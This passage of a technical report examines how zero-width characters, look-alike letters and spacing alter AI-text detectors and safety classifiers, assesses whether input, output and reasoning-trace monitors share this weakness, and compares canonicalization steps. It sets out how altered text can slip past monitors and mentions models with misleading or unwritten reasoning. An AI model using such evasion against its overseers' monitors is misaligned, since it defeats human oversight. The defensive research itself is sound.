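The log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.752 on unaltered RAID texts. Adding zero-width spaces to the machine texts raised its one-sided AUROC to 0.996 and the share of machine texts it flagged from 21% to 95%.

When the human texts contained the same characters, however, the two-sided AUROC was only 0.576. The detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts (95% confidence interval: 87% to 100%). On DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440 altered human texts.

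Shill and Nandi also measured how far the scores moved, using the gap between the average unaltered human and machine texts as the unit. In their example, zero-width spaces moved human texts 2.3 units towards "machine" and machine texts 1.4 units in the same direction. If the average unaltered human text is at 0 and the average unaltered machine text is at 1, the altered averages are 2.3 and 2.4, which are nearly equal and well above the unaltered machine average.

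A likely explanation, which the study didn't test, is that the zero-width space recurs so regularly that the language model soon starts to predict it. Half the tokens may then have a probability close to 1, which would raise the average for the whole text.

Dugan and colleagues noticed in 2024 that zero-width spaces seemed to make detectors label either everything or nothing as machine-written, and they left the explanation to future work. In their test, Binoculars flagged 99.1% of the altered machine texts and one RoBERTa detector flagged none. They did not report what share of altered human texts was flagged, so the Binoculars result looked like a success.

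### The same alteration, opposite errors

The table shows what zero-width spaces did to seven of the nine detectors on RAID.

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Machine texts flagged, before and after | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 21% → 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 23% → 79% | 81% |
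| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 74% → 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 41% → 22% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 69% → 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 24% → 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 23% → 0% | 0% |

The RoBERTa classifier failed in the opposite way to log-likelihood, classifying every text as human-written. Its one-sided AUROC of 0.02 means it scored nearly every altered machine text below nearly every ordinary human one.

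AUROC alone can mislead. RADAR's one-sided AUROC rose to 0.96 while its detection rate fell to zero, because the altered machine texts scored higher than most ordinary human texts but stayed below the threshold.

The effect of the alterations also depends on the detector's underlying language model. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts when it used GPT-Neo and 99.9% when it used its default pair of Falcon models, although the Falcon version was slightly better on unaltered text. Developers therefore can't infer from a good result on ordinary text how a detector will behave on altered text.

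Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, also tested Binoculars on RAID, but found that zero-width spaces cut its detection rate from 75.5% to 2.0%. In Shill and Nandi's test, the rate rose slightly. The difference probably comes from the thresholds, because Cui and colleagues set theirs to falsely flag only 0.1% of human texts.

Binoculars calculates a ratio that is lower for machine text. Shill and Nandi's threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 0.87, and the stricter one to about 0.80. The altered machine texts averaged 0.85, so many would count as machine-written under the first threshold but human-written under the second.

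Cui and colleagues call the underlying problem "token shattering". Texts with zero-width spaces averaged 506 tokens before cleaning and 279 after, while texts with look-alike letters averaged 489 before and 327 after.

### Cleaning the text

Shill and Nandi then cleaned the altered texts by deleting the zero-width characters, replacing look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs (folding), and applying NFKC. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, 41% of machine texts with look-alike letters still escaped a RoBERTa detector after NFKC alone, compared with 2% after folding.

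Shill and Nandi checked the repair by comparing the three-character sequences in each text with those in the original. The versions with zero-width spaces had a similarity of 0.000 before cleaning and 0.999 afterwards. The cleaned text was byte-for-byte identical to the original in 97% of cases. The other 3% differed because NFKC also changed characters that were in the original.

They then scored the cleaned texts using the same thresholds. For texts that had contained zero-width spaces, all nine detectors returned to their original detection rates. The log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate fell from 0.985 to 0.010, the rate its threshold was meant to give.

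Detection of texts with look-alike letters recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector. The 104% was for RADAR, which had caught only 24% of the unaltered machine texts, so it caught only about one more text in a hundred than it had originally.

The look-alike letters were harder to reverse exactly, and only 31% of these texts came back identical to the original. The main reason was that RAID replaces the capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike, but the table contained only the Greek one. A text with the Cyrillic letter was still readable after cleaning, but its code points differed from the original's. The average similarity to the original was still 0.988, so cleaning restored most of the text.

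Two other studies support the repair. In one, Cui and colleagues used a table of 37 look-alike letters and seven punctuation marks. Cleaning raised Binoculars' detection rate from 4.2% to 56.3% for texts with look-alike letters, and from 2.0% to 62.0% for those with zero-width spaces. Among 7,521 ordinary human texts, there were seven false alarms both before and after cleaning. The detection rates after cleaning stayed below the 75.5% for unaltered texts, but this gap may have little to do with the cleaning, because each rate comes from only about 50 texts and the groups mostly contained different documents.

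*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports a much larger test, with 672,000 texts. Its detector, trained on raw text, caught 85.78% of the machine texts with look-alike letters and 73.80% of those with zero-width spaces. On cleaned text, it caught 96.98% of both, the same share as for unaltered text. Cleaning hardly helped in the other ten categories.

Cleaning a text can only restore a detector's ordinary performance, which may be poor. After cleaning, the log-likelihood detector again caught 21% of machine texts. Shill and Nandi also found that, for eight of their nine detectors, the model that wrote a text affected performance more than any alteration did. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 for unaltered ChatGPT text but only 0.430 for text from one setting of MPT, an older model.

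### Why a larger table did worse

Shill and Nandi repeated the cleaning with Unicode's full list of 1,861 mappings. The full list could improve the cleaning only slightly on RAID, because the small table already reversed 99.3% of the substituted letters. The full list reversed 99.9%.

The full table did more damage to ordinary text than the small table, changing 330 of the 2,160 unaltered documents (15%) compared with 60 (3%). It also raised the false-positive rate on ordinary human text for four of the nine detectors, while the small table raised it for none.

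The full table sometimes gives the wrong letter. Because a capital I and a lowercase l look the same in many fonts, the table turns a look-alike of capital I into an l. This is harmless in the skeleton test, but a detector processes the cleaned text as ordinary language, where the wrong letter is a spelling mistake.

With the full table, four detectors recovered less from look-alike letters than with the small table, two recovered equally and three recovered slightly more. The RoBERTa classifier had the largest loss, recovering to 81% of its original detection rate instead of 94%. Because these results were mixed, the damage to ordinary text is a stronger argument against the full table than its effect on detection.

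The comparison of false alarms is also slightly uneven, because the version with the full table apparently merged repeated spaces as well as replacing letters. It repaired texts with extra spaces, which replacing letters can't do. When Shill and Nandi added space merging to the small table, false alarms rose for one detector, so the fairer comparison is four detectors against one. Some of the increase might also disappear if developers set the threshold using cleaned human texts, as Cui and colleagues did.

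The small table works well only if its author knows which letters to expect. Shill and Nandi's table covers the characters used in RAID, but on DetectRL it reversed only 61.8% of the substituted letters, compared with 98.0% for the full table. Shill and Nandi recommend choosing a table to match the expected alterations, but a developer often won't know what these are. The strong results on RAID are therefore closer to a best case for folding than to a typical one.

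### Word changes survive cleaning

Cleaning has no effect on ordinary synonyms, because they contain no unusual characters to delete or replace. Shill and Nandi tested texts in which, typically, 21% of the words had changed. The texts' similarity to the originals was 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after. They largely kept their meaning, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on an automated measure, compared with 0.87 for texts that another language model had paraphrased.

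Synonyms reduced the detection rate of Binoculars from 74% to 30%, and that of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo from 69% to 22%. These detectors look for the predictable words that language models tend to choose, and many of the synonyms were less predictable. The trained classifiers lost less, with RADAR falling from 24% to 16% and RoBERTa from 23% to 17%. Cui and colleagues also found that synonyms left Binoculars with a detection rate of just 14.5% after cleaning, at their stricter threshold.

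Replacing words with synonyms caused hardly any false alarms, unlike inserting zero-width spaces. The seven probability-based detectors flagged at most 0.3% of the human-written texts after the replacement, fewer than they flagged before it.

Paraphrasing raised the one-sided AUROC for five of the nine detectors but lowered the detection rate for all nine. Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20% of the paraphrased human texts. Whether these are false alarms is debatable, since a language model had rewritten each one in full.

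### What may carry over to safety classifiers

The repair of the text is the result most likely to carry over to safety classifiers, because it doesn't depend on the detector. If cleaning restores an English text exactly, a safety classifier will receive the original string and should give the same verdict as it would have without the alteration, whether right or wrong.

The size and direction of the errors are much less likely to carry over to safety classifiers. Log-likelihood measures how predictable a text is, which zero-width spaces can change directly, whereas a safety classifier normally learns to recognize harmful content. RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier are closer to a safety classifier in design, and with zero-width spaces they both missed machine-written texts rather than flagging human-written ones. But two detectors trained for a different task aren't enough to predict what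 a safety classifier would do.

The results for synonyms may not carry over to safety classifiers either. Substituting a less predictable word removes some of the evidence that a machine wrote a text, but a harmful request is still harmful when reworded. A safety classifier that responds to meaning should degrade less than Binoculars did, while one that relies on particular words could degrade more. Shill and Nandi's study didn't test safety classifiers, so it can't settle this.

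Altering both groups also applies to tests of safety classifiers, with harmless texts in place of human ones. Such tests need enough harmless text, which isn't always available. Górski and colleagues, for example, tested their Polish safety classifier on a set in which 97% of the texts had the label "crime". A program that flagged every text as crime would score 0.910 out of 1 on one standard measure. When they used the set to choose thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Their earlier finding that cleaning improved the classifier's average score is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on harmless text.

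Both of Shill and Nandi's collections are in English and date from 2024. Dugan and colleagues generated RAID's machine texts in November 2023, with models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Detection rates might differ for newer models. The cleaning also hasn't been tested on languages in which zero-width characters are part of normal spelling.

Shill and Nandi also altered the texts unusually heavily, inserting zero-width spaces throughout each one, and didn't test smaller amounts. The 98% false-positive rate therefore doesn't measure the risk for an ordinary writer whose text contains one invisible character. For look-alike letters, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* varied the number of letters changed, and fewer texts escaped the detector when fewer letters were changed.

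## Whether monitors of inputs, outputs and reasoning traces share the weakness

AI monitors may fail in the same way as keyword rules and detectors of AI-written text, because they read text through tokenizers and altered characters change what a tokenizer produces. This argument leaves out several steps, though, and the evidence for those steps differs between a filter on a model's input, a classifier on its answers and a monitor of its reasoning.

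### The argument in four premises

For a monitor to miss an altered text that still does its job, four things must be true:

1. The text that the monitor checks can contain look-alike letters, invisible characters or direction controls.
2. The monitor's preprocessing leaves them in.
3. They change the monitor's score enough to change its verdict.
4. The next reader still recovers the original meaning.

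In the 2026 email campaign, all four conditions held for a simple keyword rule. The emails contained the tag space, the rule searched the raw text without removing it, the rule therefore missed "funding", and the recipient still read the word. The conditions didn't all hold for Microsoft's filter as a whole, because most of its layers didn't depend on the word.

Let t be an ordinary text, t′ a version altered with look-alike or hidden characters, P the preprocessing and M the monitor's score, and suppose the monitor flags any text that scores at least θ. The alteration makes the monitor miss the text if M(P(t)) ≥ θ but M(P(t′)) < θ. This can happen only if P(t′) ≠ P(t), because identical strings get the same score.

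All four premises have to hold for the same text. If one study finds that a classifier is sensitive to direction controls and another finds that look-alike letters reach it intact, the two findings don't show that direction controls reach it intact. In text messages, for example, the messaging app corrupted direction controls before any spam detector could receive them.

False alarms depend only on the first three premises, because if an odd character pushes a harmless text over the threshold, the monitor has made a mistake whether or not anyone reads the text afterwards.

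### Input filters

Altered characters reach the systems that check a model's input. An assistant that reads email can receive the same phishing messages as the person it works for. Web pages, shared documents and agent skills can contain such characters too.

Whether the characters survive preprocessing depends on the filter. The Polish safety classifier from Górski and colleagues cleans the text first, as does the detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. A developer who builds a classifier on an existing language model normally keeps that model's tokenizer. Most of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared keep zero-width characters, so these characters probably reach the model in many such classifiers unless other software removes them first.

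That doesn't show how the safety classifiers of the largest AI developers handle these characters. Their software may clean a text before tokenizing it, and knowing which tokenizer they use wouldn't reveal this. Documentation would have to describe every step from receiving the text to classifying it, including any rule that flags unusual characters before another step deletes them.

Górski and colleagues altered 520 Polish prompts in several ways and compared their classifier's decisions on the altered prompts with its decisions on the originals. The table gives the results for three of the alterations as macro F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms and averages the result across categories. On the original prompts, the classifier scored 0.496 out of a possible 1.

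| Alteration | Score without cleaning | Decisions changed | Score with cleaning | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 5.5% | 0.496 | 0% |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.415 | 7.1% | 0.471 | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 10.0% | 0.485 | 2.4% |

Digits and spaces, which are ordinary characters, did more damage to this classifier than look-alike letters, which use unusual code points. Cleaning removed all of the damage from look-alike letters but only part of the damage from digits and spaces.

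The 5.5% also counts changes in both directions, so it is an upper limit on the missed detections the look-alikes caused. However, the classifier had trained on altered examples, and one without that training might do worse.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports a simpler check, in which a scanner for AI agents that make payments detected Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, zero-width characters and fullwidth letters (wide versions of the Latin alphabet made for East Asian text) without a separate decoding step. The paper records only whether the scanner detected each kind of character and gives no error rate, so it is hard to know how reliable the scanner would be on a large number of real texts.

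Text that passes an input filter then goes to the model. Published tests have found that altered characters affect some existing filters and that some models act on text people cannot see, as *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) also notes. However, Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that models without tools or hints acted on such text at most 1.1% of the time.

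There is better evidence that models recover the meaning of otherwise ordinary text with look-alike letters. In the controlled test by Altıntaş and colleagues, even small models still answered most of the English questions they had answered correctly with the original letters.

### Output classifiers

Models and the software around them can put unusual characters into an answer, sometimes unintentionally. In the best-known accidental case, in April 2025, the education company Rumi noticed narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* that the characters looked like ordinary spaces and survived pasting into Google Docs, and that people took them for a hidden watermark.

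Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* quotes OpenAI as telling Rumi that the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, can also strengthen habits unrelated to those results. Developers later complained about the same character in answers from a GPT-5 chat model.

The narrow no-break space is a modest example of the problem. Unlike a zero-width space, it leaves a visible gap, and it has legitimate uses in French typography. NFC leaves it unchanged, while NFKC and the cleaning step in BERT's tokenizer both turn it into an ordinary space, so an output classifier that used either of those two would never receive it. There seems to be no public measurement of whether it changed any safety classifier's score, so the episode shows little more than that models can produce unusual characters unprompted.

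In a more serious case, Microsoft 365 Copilot could generate links containing data the user couldn't see, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, which disclosed the flaw in August 2024. By then, the researcher's demonstrations had stopped working and Copilot no longer appeared to display such links, though Microsoft gave no details of its fix.

Some developers might also add such characters on purpose. Nemecek and colleagues studied watermarks that swap letters in a finished text for look-alikes or insert invisible characters, so that a detector with the right key can later recognize the text. The method needs no access to the model that wrote the text. If a service watermarked its answers this way, an output classifier would receive altered text unless it ran before the watermarking.

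The study also indicates roughly how many variants a text can have, which matters for any monitor built to recognize only one. A character with k possible forms, including the original, can hide log₂ k bits of information. Nemecek and colleagues averaged this figure across characters, weighted by how often each occurs in a language. For English the average was 4.78 bits per character, equivalent to about 27 forms for every character. Many of these forms, such as mathematical and fullwidth letters, are conspicuous. If only the substitutes that Unicode allows in identifiers are counted, the average falls to 1.42 bits, equivalent to fewer than three forms per character.

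Invisible characters add 2.30 bits in English, for a total of about 7.1. The total for Khmer is 2.14, since its letters have very few look-alikes. A monitor of English text therefore has to handle far more possible variants than a monitor of Khmer text, and a test in one language is weak evidence of performance in the other.

Most of the evidence on how these characters affect scores comes from two kinds of classifier. One is detectors of AI-written text, which are output classifiers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, zero-width spaces pushed some of them towards flagging almost everything and others towards flagging nothing. The other is classifiers of toxic comments, whose task is closer to safety monitoring. *Bad Characters* found large effects on two of these, but that was in 2021, and the comments were written by people. Neither result shows how a current classifier would score a harmful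 answer from a language model.

The last premise is usually easy to satisfy for outputs, because the next reader is often a person. A person can read the answer easily if the font draws the look-alike as expected and the software hides the invisible character. The premise may fail when another program reads the answer. A compiler may reject a name that contains an invisible character, as most compilers in the Trojan Source tests did, and the AI code reviewers discussed earlier check text that a compiler will read next. A web browser follows a link using the link's code points, regardless of what the user sees.

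### What developers monitor in reasoning traces

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed outline of its own monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes four automated layers, followed by a response from people:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.
- **Layer 1:** a reviewer built on a language model.
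- **Layer 2:** an agent that investigates.
- **Layer 3:** an automated investigation.

The system is meant to detect misaligned models and agents that act without authorization, early enough for people to intervene. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also listed monitoring during training and internal use among the company's ways of measuring alignment.

Reasoning traces are only part of what such a system can use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) explains that a monitor can also look at a model's actions or its activations, but that the company has so far relied on the chain of thought as well. (Chain of thought is the usual name for the text in a reasoning trace.)

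### Odd characters in a trace

Unusual characters sometimes appear when a model writes out its reasoning. In one of two cases described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), odd input sent Nvidia's open model Nemotron-3.5-Lightning into a loop. The model began with "Here's a thinking process" and described the input as a string of random-looking characters. It then produced a rare Arabic ligature (U+FC1C), a single code point for two joined letters, and repeated it until it reached its output limit. The ligature was not in the input. The paper suggests that the model may have introduced it while trying to reconstruct the text it had received.

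The other model, Qwen3-14B, first mistook a string that looked like a control code for a language, then recognized it as the marker that begins a tool call and repeated it thousands of times. That marker consists of ordinary characters, so only the Nemotron case involves unusual code points.

Even the Nemotron case is weak evidence about monitoring. It shows that a rare character can enter a model's reasoning without being copied from the input. But the model broke down and repeated one ligature thousands of times, which is easy to notice and conveys no plan. The reports about the narrow no-break space don't add evidence about reasoning traces, because they concern finished answers.

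Such characters may also get into a trace in a more ordinary way, when a model working through an email or a file quotes from it, since the quotation can include any invisible characters in the source. Removing the characters from the input would then also keep them out of the quotation. Testing would be needed to show how often models copy such characters exactly and how often they silently correct them.

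The remaining premises are even harder to assess. A trace begins as tokens inside the developer's system, and the monitor may receive those tokens, the text they stand for, or a cleaned copy. Developers' general descriptions of their monitoring layers don't specify which.

No public test appears to measure how look-alike letters, invisible characters or direction controls affect a reasoning-trace monitor, so public evidence doesn't establish whether such monitors are vulnerable. Developers may have run unpublished tests. OpenAI, for example, tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but the recorded incidents would cover altered characters only if some had involved them.

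A trace's next reader is also less obvious than an answer's. It may be a person investigating an alert, but the model also processes the trace, since each new token depends on the ones before it. An odd character could therefore disturb the reasoning as well as the monitor. In the Nemotron case, the reasoning broke down completely, leaving no meaning to recover.

### Other reasons a trace can be hard to read

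Much of the recent worry about reasoning traces is about problems other than look-alike or hidden characters, and a study of one of those problems shouldn't count as evidence about Unicode.

A trace may contain foreign words, such as a Russian word in an English trace. The word is correctly written in Cyrillic code points, and a monitor needs to understand Russian to read it. Canonicalization wouldn't help, and folding the letters into Latin ones could make the word unreadable.

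A reasoning trace may also be compressed, with missing words, private abbreviations or familiar words used in unfamiliar senses. Some of OpenAI's models have repeated odd phrases, which may just be verbal habits picked up in training. A monitor receives all these characters correctly, but the meaning of the text is hard to work out.

A third problem is reasoning that is easy to read but misleading, which can occur even in text with no look-alike or hidden characters. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

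Finally, a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and cleaning characters cannot help a monitor read that part. In September 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported concerns that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", a design that some experts saw as a step towards opaque reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable.

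OpenAI's November study is mostly about these last two problems. It used two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: how well the model can reason without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Models that were better at predicting text during pretraining, and models with certain design changes, reasoned better without a written trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over the trace.

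OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. That is a good reason to worry about relying on reasoning traces, but it isn't evidence that altered characters contribute to the problem, because neither measure tests how a monitor handles code points.

### Reasons the weakness might not carry over

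The argument depends on the next reader recovering the meaning of text with altered spelling, which a capable language model can often do. But if the protected model can read a word with a Cyrillic letter in it, a similar model used as a monitor probably can too. The argument is therefore most convincing when the monitor is much simpler than the next reader, such as a keyword rule, or when the two receive differently processed text.

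A model that can read an altered word correctly may still misclassify the text. A classifier trained to give a score may react to an unfamiliar token even if the model it was built on could have explained the word when asked. Altıntaş and colleagues found that much larger models were only modestly more robust than small ones. Strong models' ability to read altered words makes the weakness less likely in monitors built on them, but doesn't rule it out.

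Another reply is that a developer's own monitor can read the tokens, which show exactly which characters the model received or wrote, including those people can't see on the screen. But the monitor can still misjudge an altered word because the word's tokens are unusual.

Activation probes are a stronger defense, because a model that acts on the meaning of an altered word has to represent that meaning in some form in its activations, where a probe might detect it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested whether a reasoning model's unsafe answers could be predicted from its reasoning, using open models that had been made to ignore their safety training. A probe on the activations from that reasoning outperformed every text-based monitor in the test.

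Probes have since become part of working systems. Besides OpenAI's layer 0, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described systems in which probes check traffic first and a language model reviews what they flag. Google DeepMind's system checked only inputs, while Anthropic's checked the question and answer together.

But none of this tested altered characters. A probe trained only on ordinary spelling may miss the same meaning when it comes from an unusual string. A developer with access to the activations could check this fairly easily by comparing the probe's scores for the original and altered texts.

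The last reply is that another layer may catch what one layer misses. The email campaign supports this, since Microsoft's filter could also use the sender's reputation and the links. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly describes combining alignment training, sandboxing, safeguards that block some activity, and monitoring. Sandboxing is especially useful here because it restricts what a program can reach no matter how the model's instructions are spelled.

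Extra layers of monitoring help less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of altered texts. If their errors are independent, 1% of the texts get past both layers, but if they miss the same texts, 10% do. Two text classifiers with the same tokenizer and similar training are more likely to fail together than a text classifier and a check on the agent's actions. A layered system's overall detection rate therefore doesn't show whether its text classifiers can handle altered characters.

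The table rates the evidence for each type of monitor, ignoring any protection from other layers. "Moderate" means researchers have tested that type directly, but important details vary or are unknown.

| Monitor | The text can contain the characters | Preprocessing leaves them in | The verdict changes | The next reader recovers the meaning | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Yes | In some filters | In some filters, by very different amounts | Often for look-alikes, seldom for hidden text without tools or hints | Moderate |
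| Output classifier: AI-text detector | Yes | In many of those tested | Yes, in both directions | Yes, if a person reads the text | Strong |
| Output classifier: safety | Yes, sometimes by accident | Varies, often unknown | In two older classifiers of toxic comments | Yes, if a person reads the answer | Weak to moderate |
| Reasoning-trace monitor | Yes, in at least one breakdown | Unknown | No public test | Unknown | Very weak |

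## What each step of canonicalization repairs and damages

Canonicalization can mean several operations. Each repairs one kind of alteration and leaves the others in place, and most also change some text that nobody has tampered with. How much this matters depends largely on the languages a monitor must read.

### The four normalization forms

Unicode's four normalization forms differ in which equivalents they merge and in whether they put accented letters back together afterwards.

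| Form | Equivalents it merges | Accented letters |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical | Taken apart |
| NFC | Canonical | Put together where possible |
| NFKD | Canonical and compatibility | Taken apart |
| NFKC | Canonical and compatibility | Put together where possible |

Canonical equivalents, such as the two ways of storing é, should always look the same. Compatibility equivalents represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently. The Unicode Consortium's examples are a circled 1 and an ordinary 1, and a no-break space and an ordinary space.

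NFC does little harm. It doesn't change ASCII-only text (basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation) or the accented letters of the older Latin-1 character set. It permanently replaces a few duplicate characters, such as the angstrom sign (U+212B), which becomes the letter Å (U+00C5), and the ohm sign, which becomes a Greek omega, but a reader sees no difference.

Some Chinese characters are an exception. Even NFC replaces Unicode's compatibility ideographs with the standard versions, which differ slightly in shape. According to the Unicode Consortium, writers can now record the difference with a standardized variation sequence, which adds an invisible variation selector to the ideograph. A later step that deletes all invisible characters would remove the selector and lose the shape again.

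NFKC turns the mathematical letters 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 into an ordinary "Circle" and the full-width Latin letters used in East Asian text into ordinary ones, so a keyword rule can match them. But it also turns exponents into ordinary digits, so i⁹ becomes i9. It expands the fraction ¼ into a 1, a slash and a 4 without adding a space before them, so 2¼ becomes 21⁄4.

Mathematical letters also have legitimate uses. A bold or script letter in a formula often stands for something different from the plain letter, and NFKC merges the two. The Rust programming language's designers chose NFC for names partly because mathematicians may want both pi and a variant form of it in the same program. The Unicode Consortium gives a similar reason for using NFC with operators, since NFKC would treat the single symbol ∯ as the same operator as ∮∮.

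The Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to lowercasing, which is useful for finding the core meaning of a text but isn't always appropriate.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms turns the Cyrillic а into the Latin a. Normalization merges only equivalent characters, and the Unicode Consortium describes the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A as confusable but not equivalent. This is why NFKC made no difference to the look-alike letters in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*.

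The software developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, examined about 1,400 entries in Unicode 16.0's confusables.txt that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC alone turned 766 of these characters into ordinary letters or digits and left 605 unchanged, including the Cyrillic а. For the remaining 31, NFKC and the file gave different results.

### One string through the steps

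The string "Å Ⅳ pаypаl ශ්‍රී" illustrates how different canonicalization steps affect different characters. Its four parts, all taken from the Unicode standards, are the angstrom sign, the single-character Roman numeral four, "paypal" with the Cyrillic а, and the first word of the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka, which contains a zero-width joiner (U+200D).

Each row of the table applies one step to the original string, except the last row, which applies three in sequence. Folding uses the table of 47 look-alikes from *Attacking Only Half the Data*.

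| Step | Angstrom sign | Roman numeral | Cyrillic а in "paypal" | Joiner in the Sinhala word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | U+212B | U+2163 | U+0430 | Present |
| NFD | U+0041 U+030A | U+2163 | U+0430 | Present |
| NFC | U+00C5 | U+2163 | U+0430 | Present |
| NFKD | U+0041 U+030A | I and V | U+0430 | Present |
| NFKC | U+00C5 | I and V | U+0430 | Present |
| Stripping | U+212B | U+2163 | U+0430 | Deleted |
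| Folding | U+212B | U+2163 | U+0061 | Present |
| NFKC, stripping, folding | U+00C5 | I and V | U+0061 | Deleted |

Only folding repairs "paypal". The full sequence repairs it too, but it also misspells the Sinhala word, which was correct to begin with.

### Stripping and the joiners

Stripping deletes invisible characters and leaves visible ones unchanged. This does almost no harm in English, because a soft hyphen or a zero-width space rarely affects the meaning, but other languages use some of these characters in their spelling.

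The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. Both spellings are correct, so a program that deletes the character changes the meaning without leaving an apparent mistake.

The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner. The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner in the cluster of letters that makes up "Sri". The Consortium notes that the name is still legible without the space between its two words, but looks unacceptable without the joiner.

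For identifiers, such as user names, the Consortium's answer is to allow the two joiners only where they are likely to matter. An identifier system that accepts them should, in outline, permit:

- **A non-joiner between connecting letters**, where it breaks a link that the script would otherwise draw. The Persian word is an example.
- **A non-joiner after a virama**, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel, if there are letters on both sides. The Malayalam word is an example.
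- **A joiner after a virama** that follows a letter, unless a dependent vowel sign comes next. The Sinhala word is an example.

A monitor could also apply this rule to prose, keeping the joiners in these positions and deleting them everywhere else. English words would lose all their joiners, because Latin letters don't connect in this sense and have no virama.

The rule is too permissive for Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences it allows look the same with or without the joiner. The Consortium suggests that software that has script-specific information should apply tighter limits.

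The rule would also break some emojis, because it was made for names rather than messages. Di Cristofaro explains that "Face with Spiral Eyes" is a face and a dizzy symbol with a zero-width joiner between them. Neither symbol is a letter, so the rule would delete the joiner and the reader would see two emojis. "Woman Juggling" would likewise split into a person juggling and a female sign. A monitor for ordinary messages therefore needs an exception for emojis, just as Microsoft's phishing rule needed one for three flags.

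### Folding Cyrillic and Greek into Latin

Folding replaces look-alikes and leaves all other characters unchanged, including invisible ones. The 47-entry table in *Attacking Only Half the Data* contains 26 Cyrillic characters, 19 Greek ones and two others. It was designed for English text, where a Cyrillic letter is usually out of place.

The same table damages honest Russian text in the way an attacker damages English. It replaces seven of the 33 lowercase Russian letters (а, е, о, р, с, у and х) and 11 of the capitals with Latin look-alikes and leaves the rest in Cyrillic, so nearly every sentence would contain words that mix the two alphabets. A person would see hardly any difference, but a keyword rule that lists Russian words would miss many of them, and a classifier would receive unfamiliar tokens.

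The table changes four of the six letters in СігсӀе, the Consortium's all-Cyrillic version of "Circle", and has no entry for the other two, so the word becomes a mixture of scripts. The table would also damage Greek text, because it replaces five lowercase Greek letters and 14 capitals.

Shill and Nandi tested only English text, so the low rate of damage they found can't be assumed for a multilingual monitor. Boucher suggests correcting only words that mix alphabets, which would protect a Russian quotation in an English paragraph but leave the wholly Cyrillic "ѕсоре" unchanged. A program would have to decide from the surrounding text whether that string was meant as the English word "scope".

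A larger table can also change the value of a number. The Bengali digit four (৪) looks like an 8, so a table that maps characters by shape would change a price of 4 to 8. Normalization does not change the digit.

A table of single characters also can't catch some look-alikes. The Tamil word "shri" can begin with either of two letters that normally look quite different, but on some common platforms the full sequence looks identical with either one. UTS #39's data files map a single character to another character or to a sequence, so they can't map one sequence to another. Folding the two letters together everywhere would be wrong, because readers can easily tell them apart in other words.

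### Collapsing spaces

Whitespace collapsing replaces each run of spaces with a single space. It doesn't affect letters, and it can't rejoin a word split by a single space.

Shill and Nandi measured this step's effect on texts with extra spaces between words. The nine detectors kept between 0% and 92% of their usual detection rate without it, and between 90% and 100% with it. The RoBERTa classifier improved most, from 0% to 90%.

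The paper recommends the step as "free" and says it fully reverses the alteration. That is slightly too generous, because RoBERTa did not recover completely and flagged more ordinary human texts when the cleaning included this step.

Spaces can also carry meaning. The indentation in a Python program determines which instructions belong together, and a poem or a table may depend on its layout. If canonicalization also merges line breaks, the code after a one-line comment could become part of the comment. A monitor that checks both prose and code should handle spaces differently in each.

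### Treating direction controls

A program can handle direction controls in three ways. The simplest is to delete them all. As with code, deletion does little harm to a classifier's copy of the text, except that it removes the evidence of a misleading display.

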